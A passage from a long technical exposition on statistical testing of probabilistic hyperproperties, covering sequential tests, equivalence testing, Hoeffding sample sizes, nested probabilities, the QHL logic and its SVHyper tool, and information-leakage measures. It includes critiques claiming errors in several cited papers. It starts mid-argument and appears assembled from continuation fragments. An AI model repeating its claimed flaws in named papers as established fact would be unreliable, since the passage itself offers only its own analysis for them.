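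The bottom row probably lacks a verdict because of a fault in the researchers' implementation of the Wald-type test. On that grid, the robots are too far apart to collide within 8 steps, so the probability is exactly 0. The paper attributes the failure to the indifference region always containing 0. The region contains 0 only if the program leaves a gap at both ends of the interval from 0 to 0.5, and the gap at 0 is unnecessary because no probability can be lower. With η = 0.01, a plain Wald test would accept after 115 pairs.

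The Bayesian error limits bound the chance of a wrong verdict averaged over the prior, while Wald's limits apply to every value of P outside the indifference region. If P is just above 0.5, the Bayesian test with a uniform prior is wrong nearly half the time, as is the Clopper–Pearson test. The average can still be small because the prior gives little weight to values so close to the threshold. A user who expects systems to be near the threshold should therefore choose a prior that gives those values more weight.

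The test must also keep its old records for the average to stay within its limit. The published algorithm instead draws an entirely new set each time it doubles the sample size, so every check adds another chance of error.

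## The sample cost of testing whether probabilities are equal

Noninterference and many fairness requirements state that two probabilities are equal. Sampling can refute such a claim but cannot prove it, however many runs are used.

### Why samples cannot confirm equality

Suppose a test draws 1,000 runs under each of two conditions and reports whether an event's probabilities are "equal" or "different". When both probabilities are 0.5, the test reports "equal" with probability 95%. If one of them is 0.5001 instead, the chance of any verdict changes by at most 0.3 percentage points, so the test still reports "equal", now incorrectly, with probability at least 94.7%. Drawing more runs helps detect this gap, but the same problem occurs with a smaller one.

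Genin and Kelly (2017), in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, proved a general theorem about which hypotheses samples can verify. They call a hypothesis verifiable if, for every error limit, some method asserts it with at most that probability when it is false, and with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows when it is true. Under mild conditions, the verifiable hypotheses are exactly the "open" ones. An open hypothesis that is true of a distribution is also true of all sufficiently similar distributions. "The coin's bias is exactly 0.5" is not open, because any change in the bias, however small, makes it false. Its negation is open, so samples can refute the claim but not verify it.

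Samples can likewise establish that two probabilities differ, but not that they are equal. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) gives conditional dependence as an example of a verifiable hypothesis. A leak is a dependence between a secret and an output, so samples can establish that a program leaks but not that it doesn't. A method that returns "equal" until the evidence against equality is strong can still eventually settle on the right answer, but its user never knows whether it has settled yet.

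Refutation can also take arbitrarily long. *Near-Optimal Non-Parametric Sequential Tests and Confidence Sequences with Possibly Dependent Observations* (2022) recounts two results from the 1940s. Wald showed that when his sequential test is set to reject a true hypothesis with probability at most α, it rejects a false one after about ln(1/α)/D samples on average, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the truth and the hypothesis. Wald and Wolfowitz then showed that no test with the same error limit needs fewer samples on average. With α = 0.01, refuting "this coin is fair" takes about 920 tosses on average if the probability of heads is 0.55 and about 23,000 if it is 0.51.

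### Testing for a small gap

Samples can support the claim that the gap between the probabilities is at most ε. No test can tell a gap of exactly ε from one slightly larger, so the test needs an indifference region, here from ε − η to ε + η. *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* notes that with η = 0 the two hypotheses being compared would be identical. Choosing η larger than ε is also a mistake, because then even two equal probabilities fall inside the indifference region.

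*Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (Ahmadian and Torfah, 2026) treats noninterference as the largest gap over all pairs of runs with the same public inputs, a number that a user can compare with a bound. However, the printed formula averages over the secret in both terms instead of fixing it, so it returns 0 even for a program that prints a uniformly random secret bit.

Statisticians call this approach equivalence testing. The null hypothesis of an ordinary significance test is that there is no difference, and a small sample will often fail to contradict it. With 50 runs per condition and true probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, a standard test at the 5% level misses the difference about 83% of the time. In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the gap is at least ε, and we conclude that the probabilities are equivalent only if the data contradict it. The usual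 version uses two one-sided tests, one against P₁ − P₂ ≥ ε and one against P₁ − P₂ ≤ −ε. Regulators use such tests to decide whether a generic drug works like the original.

Very large samples cause the opposite problem for tests of exact equality. With ten million runs per condition, a significance test will nearly always detect a gap of 0.001 between two probabilities, even if a gap that small doesn't matter. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) notes that statisticians have long warned about hypotheses of exact equality and prefer ones that allow a range.

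An equivalence test limits the chance of wrongly accepting equivalence when the gap is ε or more. A test with an indifference region gives that guarantee only for gaps of ε + η or more. A tester who worries most about wrong acceptance can move the region down so that its upper edge is at ε.

### How many runs a fixed-size test needs

Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that works whatever the true probabilities are. Take k independent values, each from a range of width w. The probability that their average misses its expected value by η or more is at most 2·exp(−2kη²/w²). Setting this equal to α and solving for k gives

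k = w² · ln(2/α) / (2η²)

A single probability is the average of 0s and 1s, so w = 1. Budde and colleagues call this case the Okamoto bound. For a gap between two probabilities, we draw one run under each condition and subtract one result from the other. The difference is −1, 0 or 1, so w = 2, and the number of pairs needed is four times the number of runs needed for a single probability.

If all the runs are independent, the estimated gap is also the average of 2N independent values, 2X for each run under one condition and −2Y for each run under the other. Each value has a range of width 2, so k = 2N, which halves the number of pairs needed.

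| Quantity, with α = 0.05 | Formula | η = 0.05 | η = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One probability | ln(2/α)/(2η²) runs | 738 | 18,445 |
| Gap, treating each pair as one value | 2·ln(2/α)/η² pairs | 2,952 | 73,778 |
| Gap, if all runs are independent | ln(2/α)/η² pairs | 1,476 | 36,889 |

An estimate of the gap with error below η is enough for a verdict, and the test accepts if the estimate is at most ε. Halving η quadruples the number of samples needed, but raising confidence by lowering α from 0.05 to 0.001 only about doubles it.

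The larger number of pairs is valid even if the two runs in a pair depend on each other, as when both use the same random numbers. Such pairing can make the estimate far more precise than Hoeffding's inequality guarantees. The normal approximation, which comes without a guarantee, gives about 770 pairs for η = 0.05 when the two runs are independent and both probabilities are near 0.5, but only about 77 when the runs disagree in 5% of pairs.

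### The expected cost of the sequential test

Wald's test stops as soon as the evidence suffices, so the number of samples it needs depends on the true probability. For the claim that P is above 0.5, with α = β = 0.01, the thresholds for the log-likelihood ratio Λ are ±ln 99, or about ±4.595. Each "true" adds ln((0.5 + η)/(0.5 − η)) to Λ and each "false" subtracts the same amount, so the test only needs to track the difference between the two counts. It stops when this difference reaches c in either direction, where c is 23 for η = 0.05 and 115 for η = 0.01.

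The expected number of samples is the expected final value of Λ divided by its average change per sample. At the upper edge of the region for η = 0.05, P is 0.55:

1. The test ends near +4.595 with probability 0.99 and near −4.595 with probability 0.01, so the expected final value is 0.98 × 4.595 ≈ 4.503.
2. Each sample changes Λ by +0.2007 with probability 0.55 and by −0.2007 with probability 0.45, an average of 0.02007.
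3. The expected number of samples is 4.503/0.02007 ≈ 224.

For η = 0.01, the average change at the edge is only 0.0008, and the result is about 5,630. Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma (2025), in *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio*, give an exact formula for any true P. With r = (1 − P)/P, it simplifies to

expected samples = c/(2P − 1) · (1 − r^c)/(1 + r^c)

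| True P | η = 0.05 (c = 23) | η = 0.01 (c = 115) | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 529 | 13,225 | 25 |
| 0.51 | 495 | 5,636 | 11 |
| 0.55 | 226 | 1,150 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 58 | 288 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 29 | 144 | 5 |

The values at the edges are slightly higher than Wald's approximation because c must be a whole number. At P = 0.5, where neither verdict is wrong, the expected sample size reaches its maximum of c².

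Pabbaraju and colleagues prove that, at the two edges, any rule with a lower total error than this one needs more samples in total. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (Balsubramani, 2026) derives limits of this kind for many sequential problems from a single chain of steps. For a test between two hypotheses, the limit is again about ln(1/α) divided by the divergence between them.

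A fixed-size test between 0.45 and 0.55 with the same error limits needs about 540 samples, so the sequential test saves 58% when P is 0.45 or 0.55 and almost nothing when P is 0.5. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, proved for a continuous version of the problem that the saving at the two tested values is between 36% and 75% whenever the error limits are equal. The saving grows slowly as the limits get stricter, and reaching 74% would take an error limit of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰. With very unequal limits, the saving can almost disappear under the less favourable hypothesis.

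The ratios in the table reflect how the sample cost depends on η. Far from the threshold, the second fraction in the formula is close to 1, so the sample cost is about c/(2P − 1). Since c is about (ln 99)/(4η), this grows as 1/η. At the edge of the region, 2P − 1 equals 2η, so the sample cost grows as 1/η².

This explains a pattern in the experiments with HyperPCTL*. For the GabFeed login with a time limit of 60 and a tolerance ε of 0.05, reducing η from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the average number of samples from 550 to 5,500. If the true gap had been at the edge of the region each time, the increase would have been a hundredfold. For two probabilities near 0.5, Λ changes by about 4η times the distance between the gap and ε in each round. Both averages therefore correspond to a gap that exceeds the tolerance by about 0.2.

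Most of those samples were needed only because η was small. At P = 0.7, a test with η = 0.2 needs about 15 samples, compared with 288 for η = 0.01. But with η = 0.2, the test gives no guarantee if P is 0.6.

### Rare events

An estimate with an error of η = 0.01 gives almost no information about an event with probability 0.001. Estimating the probability to within 10% of its value requires η = 0.0001, which takes 184 million runs under Hoeffding's inequality. This inequality covers the worst case, a probability near 0.5, where results vary most. By the normal approximation, about 384,000 runs are enough. Budde and colleagues point to AdaSelect and EBStop, two sequential methods designed for relative errors.

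Showing that a gap is small can take far fewer runs. If the event never occurs in 2,995 runs under each of two conditions, a tester can accept that the gap is at most 0.001, with an error probability below 5%. If the gap were larger, the event would have a probability above 0.001 under at least one condition, and the chance of it never occurring in 2,995 runs under that condition would be below 5%.

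Testing the ratio of two small probabilities requires runs in which the event occurs. In the thread race, l ends as 1 in one run out of 4,096 if h = 5 and in one out of 16,384 if h = 6. Suppose a tester draws equally many runs with each secret and looks only at those in which l ends as 1. If the probabilities were equal, half of these runs would come from h = 5, but with a ratio of 4, the share is 80%. Wald's test between shares of 0.5 and 0.8, with α = β = 0.01, needs about 23 such runs on average. Collecting them takes about 77,000 runs with each secret.

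### Many equalities at once

A noninterference formula may require 1,000 gaps to be at most ε, one for each public output or pair of secrets. The tester accepts the whole specification only if every test accepts. If one gap is too large, the test for that gap wrongly accepts with probability at most α, so α needs no correction for the number of tests. Wrong rejections accumulate, however, because a single one rejects the whole specification. With β = 0.01, a compliant system could trigger ten wrong rejections on average.

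The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the error limit by the number of tests. It works because the probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the individual error probabilities, even if the tests depend on each other. With β = 0.01/1,000, Wald's rejection threshold moves from −4.6 to −11.5, while the acceptance threshold stays at 4.6. Accepting a compliant system therefore takes about as many samples as before.

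A tester who wants to know which gaps are too large has to limit errors in both directions. With Hoeffding's inequality, testing 1,000 gaps at η = 0.05 with a total error of 0.05 takes 4,239 pairs per gap, compared with 1,476 for a single gap, because the number of pairs per gap grows only logarithmically with the number of gaps. If a few false alarms are acceptable, the tester can instead use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps and usually takes fewer runs.

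Tests can also share runs. A hundred secrets form 4,950 pairs, and testing each pair with fresh runs would take about 48 million runs. The correction remains valid if every test reuses the same 4,879 runs per secret, which reduces the total to about 488,000.

Numerical observables, such as running times, need no correction for the number of thresholds. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which Budde and colleagues recommend for estimating expected rewards, bounds the error of the estimated probability of finishing within t for all t at once. Its formula is the same as Hoeffding's for a single probability, so 738 runs suffice for η = 0.05. Estimating the gap between two secrets' probabilities to within 0.05 at every time limit takes 3,506 runs with each secret.

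### Whole distributions

Distributional equality requires every outcome of an observable to have the same probability under both conditions. Checking the outcomes one by one with a fixed tolerance can miss large differences. Suppose 1,000 answers are equally likely under one condition, while under the other only 500 of them occur, each with twice its original probability. Each answer's probability changes by only 0.001, but the total probability of the 500 missing answers falls from 0.5 to 0.

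The ℓ₁ distance, the sum of the absolute differences over all outcomes, captures this. It is twice the largest gap for any set of outcomes, and in the example it is 1. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, determined how many samples it takes to distinguish equal distributions over n outcomes from ones at least a distance d apart. Apart from a constant factor, the number is

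max(n^(2/3)/d^(4/3), n^(1/2)/d²)

Estimating the distributions would take n/d² samples. The test is guaranteed to answer correctly with probability 2/3, and repeating it several times and taking the majority answer quickly reduces the chance of error.

Their test counts how often each outcome i occurs in the two samples, Xᵢ and Yᵢ times, and adds up

((Xᵢ − Yᵢ)² − Xᵢ − Yᵢ) / (Xᵢ + Yᵢ)

over all outcomes that occur. If the distributions are equal, each occurrence is equally likely to fall in either sample, and the sum is 0 on average. A large sum means that the distributions differ. An outcome that occurs only once contributes (1 − 1)/1 = 0. One that occurs twice contributes 1 if both occurrences are in the same sample and −1 if they are in different samples. All the evidence therefore comes from repeated outcomes.

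A tolerance was unavoidable for single probabilities, but allowing one here makes the problem much harder. Canonne and colleagues studied how many more samples a test needs when it must also accept distributions that are close but not equal. If "close" means within half the distance that counts as "far", the number of samples grows as n/log n instead of n^(2/3). The next table gives orders of magnitude without constant factors, and its right-hand column uses the lower bound from Canonne and colleagues.

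| Possible outcomes | Equal, or at least 0.1 apart | At most 0.05 apart, or at least 0.1 apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10³ | 7 × 10³ |
| 1 million | 2 × 10⁵ | 2 × 10⁶ |
| 10⁴⁷ (ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000) | 5 × 10³² | 2 × 10⁴⁶ |

This test cannot be used on the full text of a language model's answers, even if the answers are only ten tokens long. If no text occurs twice, the sum above is exactly 0 and the test returns "equal", even when the two conditions have no possible text in common.

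These are worst-case figures, and a model that often produces the same output is easier to test. Chan and colleagues give a test for the ℓ₂ distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences, and the number of samples it needs does not depend on n. The squared distance equals the pair agreement under one condition plus that under the other, minus twice the probability that a run from one condition matches a run from the other. The two distributions are equal exactly when this distance is zero, so equality over any number of outcomes can be written as a single equation between three probabilities, of the kind that HyperPCTL* can express.

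If both pair agreements are at most b, detecting an ℓ₂ distance of s takes about √b/s² samples. The distance is at most √(2b), so the test needs at least about 1/(2√b) samples. That is 5 samples if two runs agree 1% of the time, but 500,000 if they agree once in 10¹² pairs. The ℓ₂ distance can also be tiny when the ℓ₁ distance is large. In the example with 1,000 answers, the squared ℓ₂ distance is only 0.001.

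The alternative is to choose an observable with few outcomes, such as "yes", "no" and "other". If its distribution differs between two conditions, so does the distribution of full texts. The test can still miss differences in the full texts, because two conditions can produce "yes" equally often but with different reasons.

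## Nested probabilities and worst cases over inputs

The tests so far compare a few fixed conditions, such as two secrets. Most systems accept many inputs, and a requirement can concern the average input, most inputs or every input. These cases need very different numbers of runs, and sampling often cannot determine whether a requirement holds for every input.

### Samples inside samples

The requirement "for most runs π₁, most runs π₂ agree with it" puts one probability inside another. With both thresholds at 0.8, it is

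P^π₁(P^π₂(agree) > 0.8) > 0.8

The inner condition is about a probability, so a tester cannot check it from a run π₁ alone. The tester has to keep π₁ fixed, draw many runs π₂, count how many agree with π₁, and then repeat this for another π₁.

Too few inner runs cause an error that extra outer runs cannot remove. Suppose a program gives one particular answer with probability 0.85, and two runs agree if their answers match. The inner condition is then true for 85% of runs π₁, so the formula is true. With ten inner runs, at least nine must agree for the frequency to exceed 0.8, which happens for only 54% of the runs that gave the common answer. As the tester draws more runs π₁, the estimate of the outer probability therefore converges to 0.46 instead of 0.85. It converges to 0.76 with 100 inner runs and to 0.85 with 1,000.

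This example has a shortcut. Two answers can't both have a probability above 0.8, so the formula is true exactly when some answer has one. Looser kinds of agreement, such as finishing within a second of each other, generally have no such shortcut.

Without the inner threshold, the formula would be an average of averages, and one run π₂ for each π₁ would be enough. Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2017), in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators*, showed that both sample sizes generally have to grow if the outer level depends non-linearly on the inner estimate. For smooth non-linear functions, cutting the typical error to a tenth takes 100 times as many runs without nesting, 1,000 times as many with one nested level and 10,000 times as many with two. A threshold is a jump, so inner errors matter most close to it. *Multilevel nested simulation for efficient risk estimation* (2018) describes adaptive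 methods that vary the number of inner runs and need about 316 times as many runs for the same improvement.

### Dividing the error budget

One approach is to make all the inner verdicts correct together with high probability. Suppose the tester wants η = 0.05 at both levels and a total error probability of 0.05, split equally between the levels. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes 877 outer runs. Each inner verdict may then be wrong with probability at most 0.025/877, which takes 2,232 inner runs per outer run, or about 1.96 million inner runs in total.

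Accepting a few wrong inner verdicts requires fewer runs. If each verdict is wrong with probability at most 0.01, the expected share of positive verdicts is within 0.01 of the true outer probability. Using η = 0.04 at the outer level allows for this difference, and the total falls to about 1.22 million runs.

*Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL* takes this approach and widens the outer test's undecided band by the largest inner error. If the inner condition must hold at every step until some event, errors add up over the steps. In the paper's example, a robot must reach its goal within 8 steps, and at each step before that its probability of colliding with a second robot must be at most 0.5. To keep the combined error below 0.05, the inner tests need an error limit of 0.05/9, or about 0.006.

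With α = β = 0.01, the Bayesian test needed 16 to 40 outer runs on average, not counting inner runs. The Wald-type test gave no verdict within 30 minutes in any setting. The paper attributes this to the exponential growth of computation with nesting depth, but the implementation fault described earlier is a more likely cause. The robots start in opposite corners, so the inner probability of no collision is exactly 1 at the first step, and the program leaves an unnecessary gap there.

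The Bayesian error limits are also weaker inside a nested formula, because they hold only on average over the prior. The inner probabilities follow the distribution produced by the runs π₁, which may differ from the prior. If many of them lie close to the threshold, the fraction of wrong inner verdicts can far exceed the limits.

Wang and colleagues instead bound the number of wrong inner verdicts. With 1,000 outer runs and an inner error limit of 0.01, the probability that more than 20 verdicts are wrong is below 0.2%. If 930 verdicts are positive, the tester can treat the true count as between 910 and 950. The printed formula for these limits swaps "minimum" and "maximum", so a program that follows it would never reach a verdict.

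Their inner tests have no indifference region, so a test needs on the order of 1/x² runs when the inner probability for π₁ is a small distance x from the threshold. If the inner probabilities are spread continuously across the threshold, the average number of runs is infinite. An indifference region limits this number, but the test can then return either verdict for any π₁ whose inner probability lies in the region. If 10% of the runs π₁ are of this kind, the outer probability remains uncertain by 0.1, however many runs the tester draws.

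### Quantitative Hyper-Logic

Ahmadian and Torfah designed Quantitative Hyper-Logic (QHL), in which the value of a formula is a number that the user can compare with a bound. Its formulas apply numerical functions to runs and combine the results with sums, differences, absolute values and three quantifiers: E π for the average over runs π, MAX π for the highest value and MIN π for the lowest. For example, let match(π₁, π₂) be 1 if the guess in π₁ is the password in π₂, and 0 otherwise. Then

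MAX π₁. E π₂. match(π₁, π₂)

is the probability that an attacker's best single guess succeeds. The same pattern covers many measures of leakage.

For functions that return only 0 or 1, MIN corresponds to "for all" in HyperLTL and MAX to "there exists". Like those quantifiers, MIN and MAX also cover possible runs that have probability zero, such as the message sender's endless retries. QHL has no comparisons inside a formula, so it cannot directly express "for most runs π₁, most runs π₂".

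A quantifier can also carry a condition, such as "π₂ has the same public input as π₁". SVHyper, the prototype tool for QHL, handles conditions by rejection sampling, drawing runs and discarding those that violate the condition. If a run meets the condition with probability q, each accepted run takes 1/q draws on average. The tool can save time by stopping a run as soon as it violates the condition, or by starting the simulator from the required state if the simulator allows this.

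### How SVHyper divides the work

The user chooses a total error η and an error probability α, and SVHyper distributes them as follows:

1. Each quantifier gets an equal share of η.
2. Each quantifier reserves half of its error probability for its own sampling and half for errors in the inner values.
3. E computes its sample size from Hoeffding's inequality and divides the inner half equally among its samples.
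4. MAX and MIN draw batches until their estimate is precise enough. The m-th batch gets a fraction 6/(π²m²) of the inner half, where π is the number 3.14…. These fractions add up to 1 over infinitely many batches, so the budget never runs out.

For MAX, the tool extrapolates beyond the sampled values. It sets a high cutoff u, such as the 95th percentile, and fits a generalized Pareto distribution with scale s and shape ξ to the amounts by which values exceed u. If ξ is negative, the fit implies an upper limit of u − s/ξ, which the tool uses as its estimate of the maximum. With u = 0.8 and s = 0.05, the estimate is 0.9 for a shape of −0.5 but 1.0 for a shape of −0.25. The tool keeps sampling until the estimate's error, calculated with a normal approximation, is below the quantifier's share of η. MIN works the same way at the lower end.

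In the password experiment, η is 0.02 and α is 0.05. The formulas above give 50,891 inner runs per guess in the first batch of 100 guesses, 57,822 in the second and 61,877 in the third. The three batches total 17,059,000 runs, exactly the number reported for 10,000 passwords, so the outer level used only 300 guesses. The other rows follow in the same way.

| Possible passwords | Guesses | Total runs | Estimate | True value |
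| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁴ | 300 | 17.1 million | 0.188 | 0.185 |
| 10⁶ | 300 | 17.1 million | 0.076 | 0.074 |
| 10⁸ | 400 | 23.5 million | 0.069 | 0.068 |
| 10¹⁰ | 400 | 23.5 million | 0.057 | 0.055 |
| 10¹² | 600 | 37.1 million | 0.052 | 0.050 |

These results are accurate, but they probably don't test the extrapolation. If the model draws each guess as often as users choose it, the best guess makes up 5% to 18.5% of the sample, and taking the highest value would find it. All five estimates are slightly too high, as the highest of many noisy values usually is. If the model drew guesses uniformly from 10¹² passwords, 600 draws would include the best one with probability below one in a billion.

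Another experiment simulates a chip whose power consumption depends on a secret key. The formula averages the difference in power between a run π₁ and runs with the same plaintext, then takes the worst case over π₁. For a 16-bit register, SVHyper used 341 million runs and estimated 21.2 millivolts. The true value was 22, and the allowed error was 4. A 4-bit register took 640,000 runs.

The allowed error can be too large for the result to be useful. For a relay that mixes messages to hide their senders, SVHyper correctly estimated that the smallest group of possible senders has three members. But the allowed error was two, so the guarantee alone only places the group size between one and five, and a group of one means the sender has no anonymity.

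### Where the guarantee fails

Ahmadian and Torfah state that the final estimate is within η of the true value with probability at least 1 − α. For formulas that use only E, Hoeffding's inequality supports this at any sample size. For MAX and MIN, the proof has several gaps:

- The excesses follow a generalized Pareto distribution only in the limit, as the cutoff approaches the maximum, and only if the tail is regular enough. With 300 guesses and a cutoff at the 95th percentile, the tool fits the distribution to about 15 values.
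- The normal approximation also holds only for large samples, and the standard theory requires a shape above −0.5. Values spread evenly up to their maximum have a shape of −1.
- The tool stops the first time its error estimate is small enough. Budde and colleagues found the same practice unsound for Clopper–Pearson intervals.
- The proof assumes that if no inner value is off by more than some amount, the maximum isn't either. This is true of the highest value in a sample but not of a fitted endpoint. Small errors can turn a negative shape into a positive one, which makes the estimate infinite.

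The fit also needs a continuous tail. If a function returns only 0 or 1, all the excesses are identical and the fit fails. For such functions, SVHyper's MAX returns 1 as soon as it finds a 1, and returns 0 after a long enough run of 0s. Ahmadian and Torfah acknowledge that this relaxes the maximum to a quantile, so an answer of 0 means only that 1s are rare.

In one of Ahmadian and Torfah's tests, SVHyper reported that a controller for I2C, a common hardware bus, satisfied a noninterference property, but MCHyper, an exact model checker, found a violation. They attribute the difference to the rarity of violations. Violations are especially rare here because the property constrains only pairs of runs whose inputs match at every step. If the inputs are random, even three input bits have only about a one in a billion chance of matching over ten steps, so nearly all pairs satisfy the property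 trivially. Giving both runs the required matching inputs would make the test far more sensitive.

### What a sample without failures shows

If a share q of inputs fails, the probability of drawing n independent inputs without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 0.01, this first falls below 5% at n = 299, so a tester who sees no failures in 299 draws can conclude with 95% confidence that the failing share is below 1%. For other small upper limits on the failing share, the number of draws needed is about 3 divided by the limit. One failure in 299 draws raises the 95% upper limit to about 1.6%.

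Random draws cannot rule out a rare bad input, however they are analyzed, for the same reason that samples cannot confirm equality. If a system always fails on one input, and that input is drawn with probability one in a billion, a million draws include it with probability 0.1%, so any test based on those draws accepts the system almost as often as a flawless one. Fitting a tail helps only if the worst inputs follow the same smooth trend as less extreme inputs.

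The failing share also depends on how the tester draws inputs. An attacker who knows the bad input can use it every time.

### The average input, most inputs and every input

The next table compares three requirements on the probability that a system fails on an input.

| System | Average at most 0.05 | At most 0.1 for 99% of inputs | At most 0.1 for every input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every input fails 5% of the time | True | True | True |
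| 5% of inputs always fail, the rest never | True | False | False |
| One input in a million always fails, the rest never | True | True | False |

Running each of many random inputs once is enough to estimate the average, but it cannot distinguish the top two systems, since 5% of runs fail in both. Running each input twice distinguishes them, because both runs fail 0.25% of the time in the top system and 5% of the time in the middle one.

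If no run fails, testing each input more than once is wasteful. After 29,956 runs without a failure, each on a new random input, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the average failure probability is below 0.0001. Fewer than 1% of inputs can then fail with probability 0.01 or more, because otherwise the average would be at least 0.01 × 0.01. Testing 299 inputs 299 times each takes 89,401 runs and supports a slightly weaker conclusion.

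Sampling can establish that a requirement holds for every input if there are few enough inputs to test each one. Rainforth and colleagues note that a nested problem with finitely many outer values splits into separate ordinary ones. For 100 inputs, 1,659 runs on each are enough to estimate all the failure probabilities, and therefore the highest, to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. When there are too many inputs to test individually, the tester needs an exact method or knowledge of the system's structure that links untested inputs to tested ones.

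## Measuring information leakage from samples

Even a correct password checker violates noninterference, because an observer who sees it reject a guess learns that the guess is not the password. Chatzikokolakis, Alvim and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions*, note that preventing all leakage is often impractical and ask whether one can argue that the remaining leaks are small. Making that argument requires a measure of how much a system leaks.

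### Measures of leakage

Let X be the secret and Y the output. The system is a channel, a table of the probability of each output for each secret. Leakage also depends on the prior p(x), the probability of each secret before the observer sees the output.

Mutual information measures how much the output reduces the observer's uncertainty on average. The uncertainty is the entropy H(X) = −Σ p(x) · log₂ p(x), which is 1 bit for a fair coin. With H(X|Y) for the average entropy that remains once the output is known,

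I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The highest mutual information over all priors is the channel's capacity.

Bayes vulnerability is the probability that the observer's best single guess is right. It is V(X) = maxₓ p(x) before the observer sees the output and V(X|Y) = Σ_y maxₓ p(x, y) afterwards. Min-entropy leakage is log₂(V(X|Y)/V(X)), so it is 1 bit if the output doubles the chance of a correct guess.

For example, let the secret be a fair bit h, and let the output be 1 with probability 0.6 if h = 1 and 0.4 if h = 0.

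| | Output 0 | Output 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| h = 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| h = 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The observer's best guess is the output itself, which is right with probability 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Min-entropy leakage is therefore log₂(0.6/0.5) = 0.263 bits. After either output, the observer's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, which give an entropy of 0.971 bits, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.971 = 0.029 bits.

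Gain functions model other kinds of attacker. A gain function g(w, x) gives the reward for guess w when the secret is x, and the vulnerability is the highest expected reward over all guesses, max_w Σₓ p(x) · g(w, x). If the reward is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, this is Bayes vulnerability. For an attacker with three tries at a password, w is a set of three passwords, and the reward is 1 if the set contains the right one and 0 otherwise.

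### Why the measures disagree

In *Hybrid Statistical Estimation of Mutual Information and its Application to Information Flow*, Biondi, Kawamoto and colleagues (2018) associate mutual information with an attacker who can ask yes-or-no questions about the secret after seeing the output. Min-entropy leakage assumes an attacker who makes a single guess, and the two measures can differ by a large amount.

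| System | Mutual information (bits) | Min-entropy leakage (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noisy bit from the example | 0.029 | 0.263 |
| One guess at 10,000 equally likely passwords | 0.0015 | 1 |
| Prints a random 64-bit secret if its last three bits are 0, otherwise prints nothing | 8.17 | 61 |
| Prints the last 8 bits of a random 64-bit secret | 8 | 8 |
| Reports a bit correctly 80% of the time, if the bit is 1 with probability 0.9 | 0.105 | 0 |

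One try at the password checker raises the attacker's chance of guessing the password from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, because the attacker can guess another password after a rejection. This doubling counts as one bit of leakage, although the attacker has usually learned almost nothing.

The two 64-bit programs have nearly equal mutual information, but the first reveals the whole secret one time in eight, while the second always leaves 56 bits to guess. *F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) attributes this pattern to Geoffrey Smith.

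In the bottom row, the best guess is 1 whatever the output is, so seeing the output doesn't help an attacker who has one guess. Zero min-entropy leakage therefore does not imply noninterference in general, though it does when all secrets are equally likely. In that case, min-entropy leakage is also at least as large as mutual information.

All these figures are for one run. If the secret stays the same, n independent runs leak at most n times the mutual information of one run, but the total can still be large. An attacker who guesses the majority value among 100 outputs of the noisy bit is right about 98% of the time.

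### Leakage bounds as hyperproperties

HyperPCTL* allows logarithms of probabilities, so it can state that a system leaks at most λ bits:

Σ_{x,y} P^π(h_π = x ∧ o_π = y) · log₂ [ P^π(h_π = x ∧ o_π = y) / (P^π(h_π = x) · P^π(o_π = y)) ] ≤ λ

The sum leaves out combinations with probability zero. For gain functions, Ahmadian and Torfah use three nested quantifiers:

E π₀. MAX π₁. E π₂ (with the same output as π₀). g(π₁, π₂) ≤ λ

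Run π₀ supplies an output, π₁ supplies a guess, and π₂ supplies a secret consistent with the output. The limit on min-entropy leakage is b bits when λ is 2^b · V(X) and g rewards exact matches.

A test of equal probabilities covers only one event, so it can miss a leak that a leakage bound on the whole channel would include. Suppose a program with a secret bit h tosses a fair coin c and publishes two bits, c and c XOR h. Each published bit is 1 with probability 1/2 whatever h is, so testing the two bits separately reveals no leak. But together they determine h exactly, which is a leak of 1 bit.

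Checking a program branch by branch can overstate its leakage. If a program prints a secret bit h with probability 1/2 and 1 − h otherwise, each branch alone leaks 1 bit, but the program leaks nothing. Biondi and colleagues cite this lack of compositionality as a reason leakage is hard to compute, because an analyst must first combine all branches into one joint distribution.

### Bias in counting

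In the basic black-box method, an analyst chooses the secrets, runs the system n times, and counts how often each secret occurs with each output. Dividing the counts by n gives an estimate of the joint distribution, which the analyst can use to compute any of the measures. Chatzikokolakis, Chothia and Guha developed this method for mutual information and capacity in *Statistical Measurement of Information Leakage*. They note that if the analysis leaves out something an attacker can observe, it gives only a lower bound on the leakage.

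Without a correction, the method reports leaks that don't exist. Take two equally likely secrets, 1,000 equally likely outputs and 10,000 runs of a system that leaks nothing. Each output occurs about ten times, and its occurrences rarely split five to five between the secrets. A split of six to four looks just like the noisy bit. These chance imbalances cannot cancel out, because each one adds to the estimate. With I secrets and J outputs, the average excess in bits is about

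(I − 1)(J − 1) / (2n · ln 2) = 999 / (20,000 × 0.693) ≈ 0.072

This is more than twice the true leakage of the noisy bit. The standard correction subtracts the excess from the estimate.

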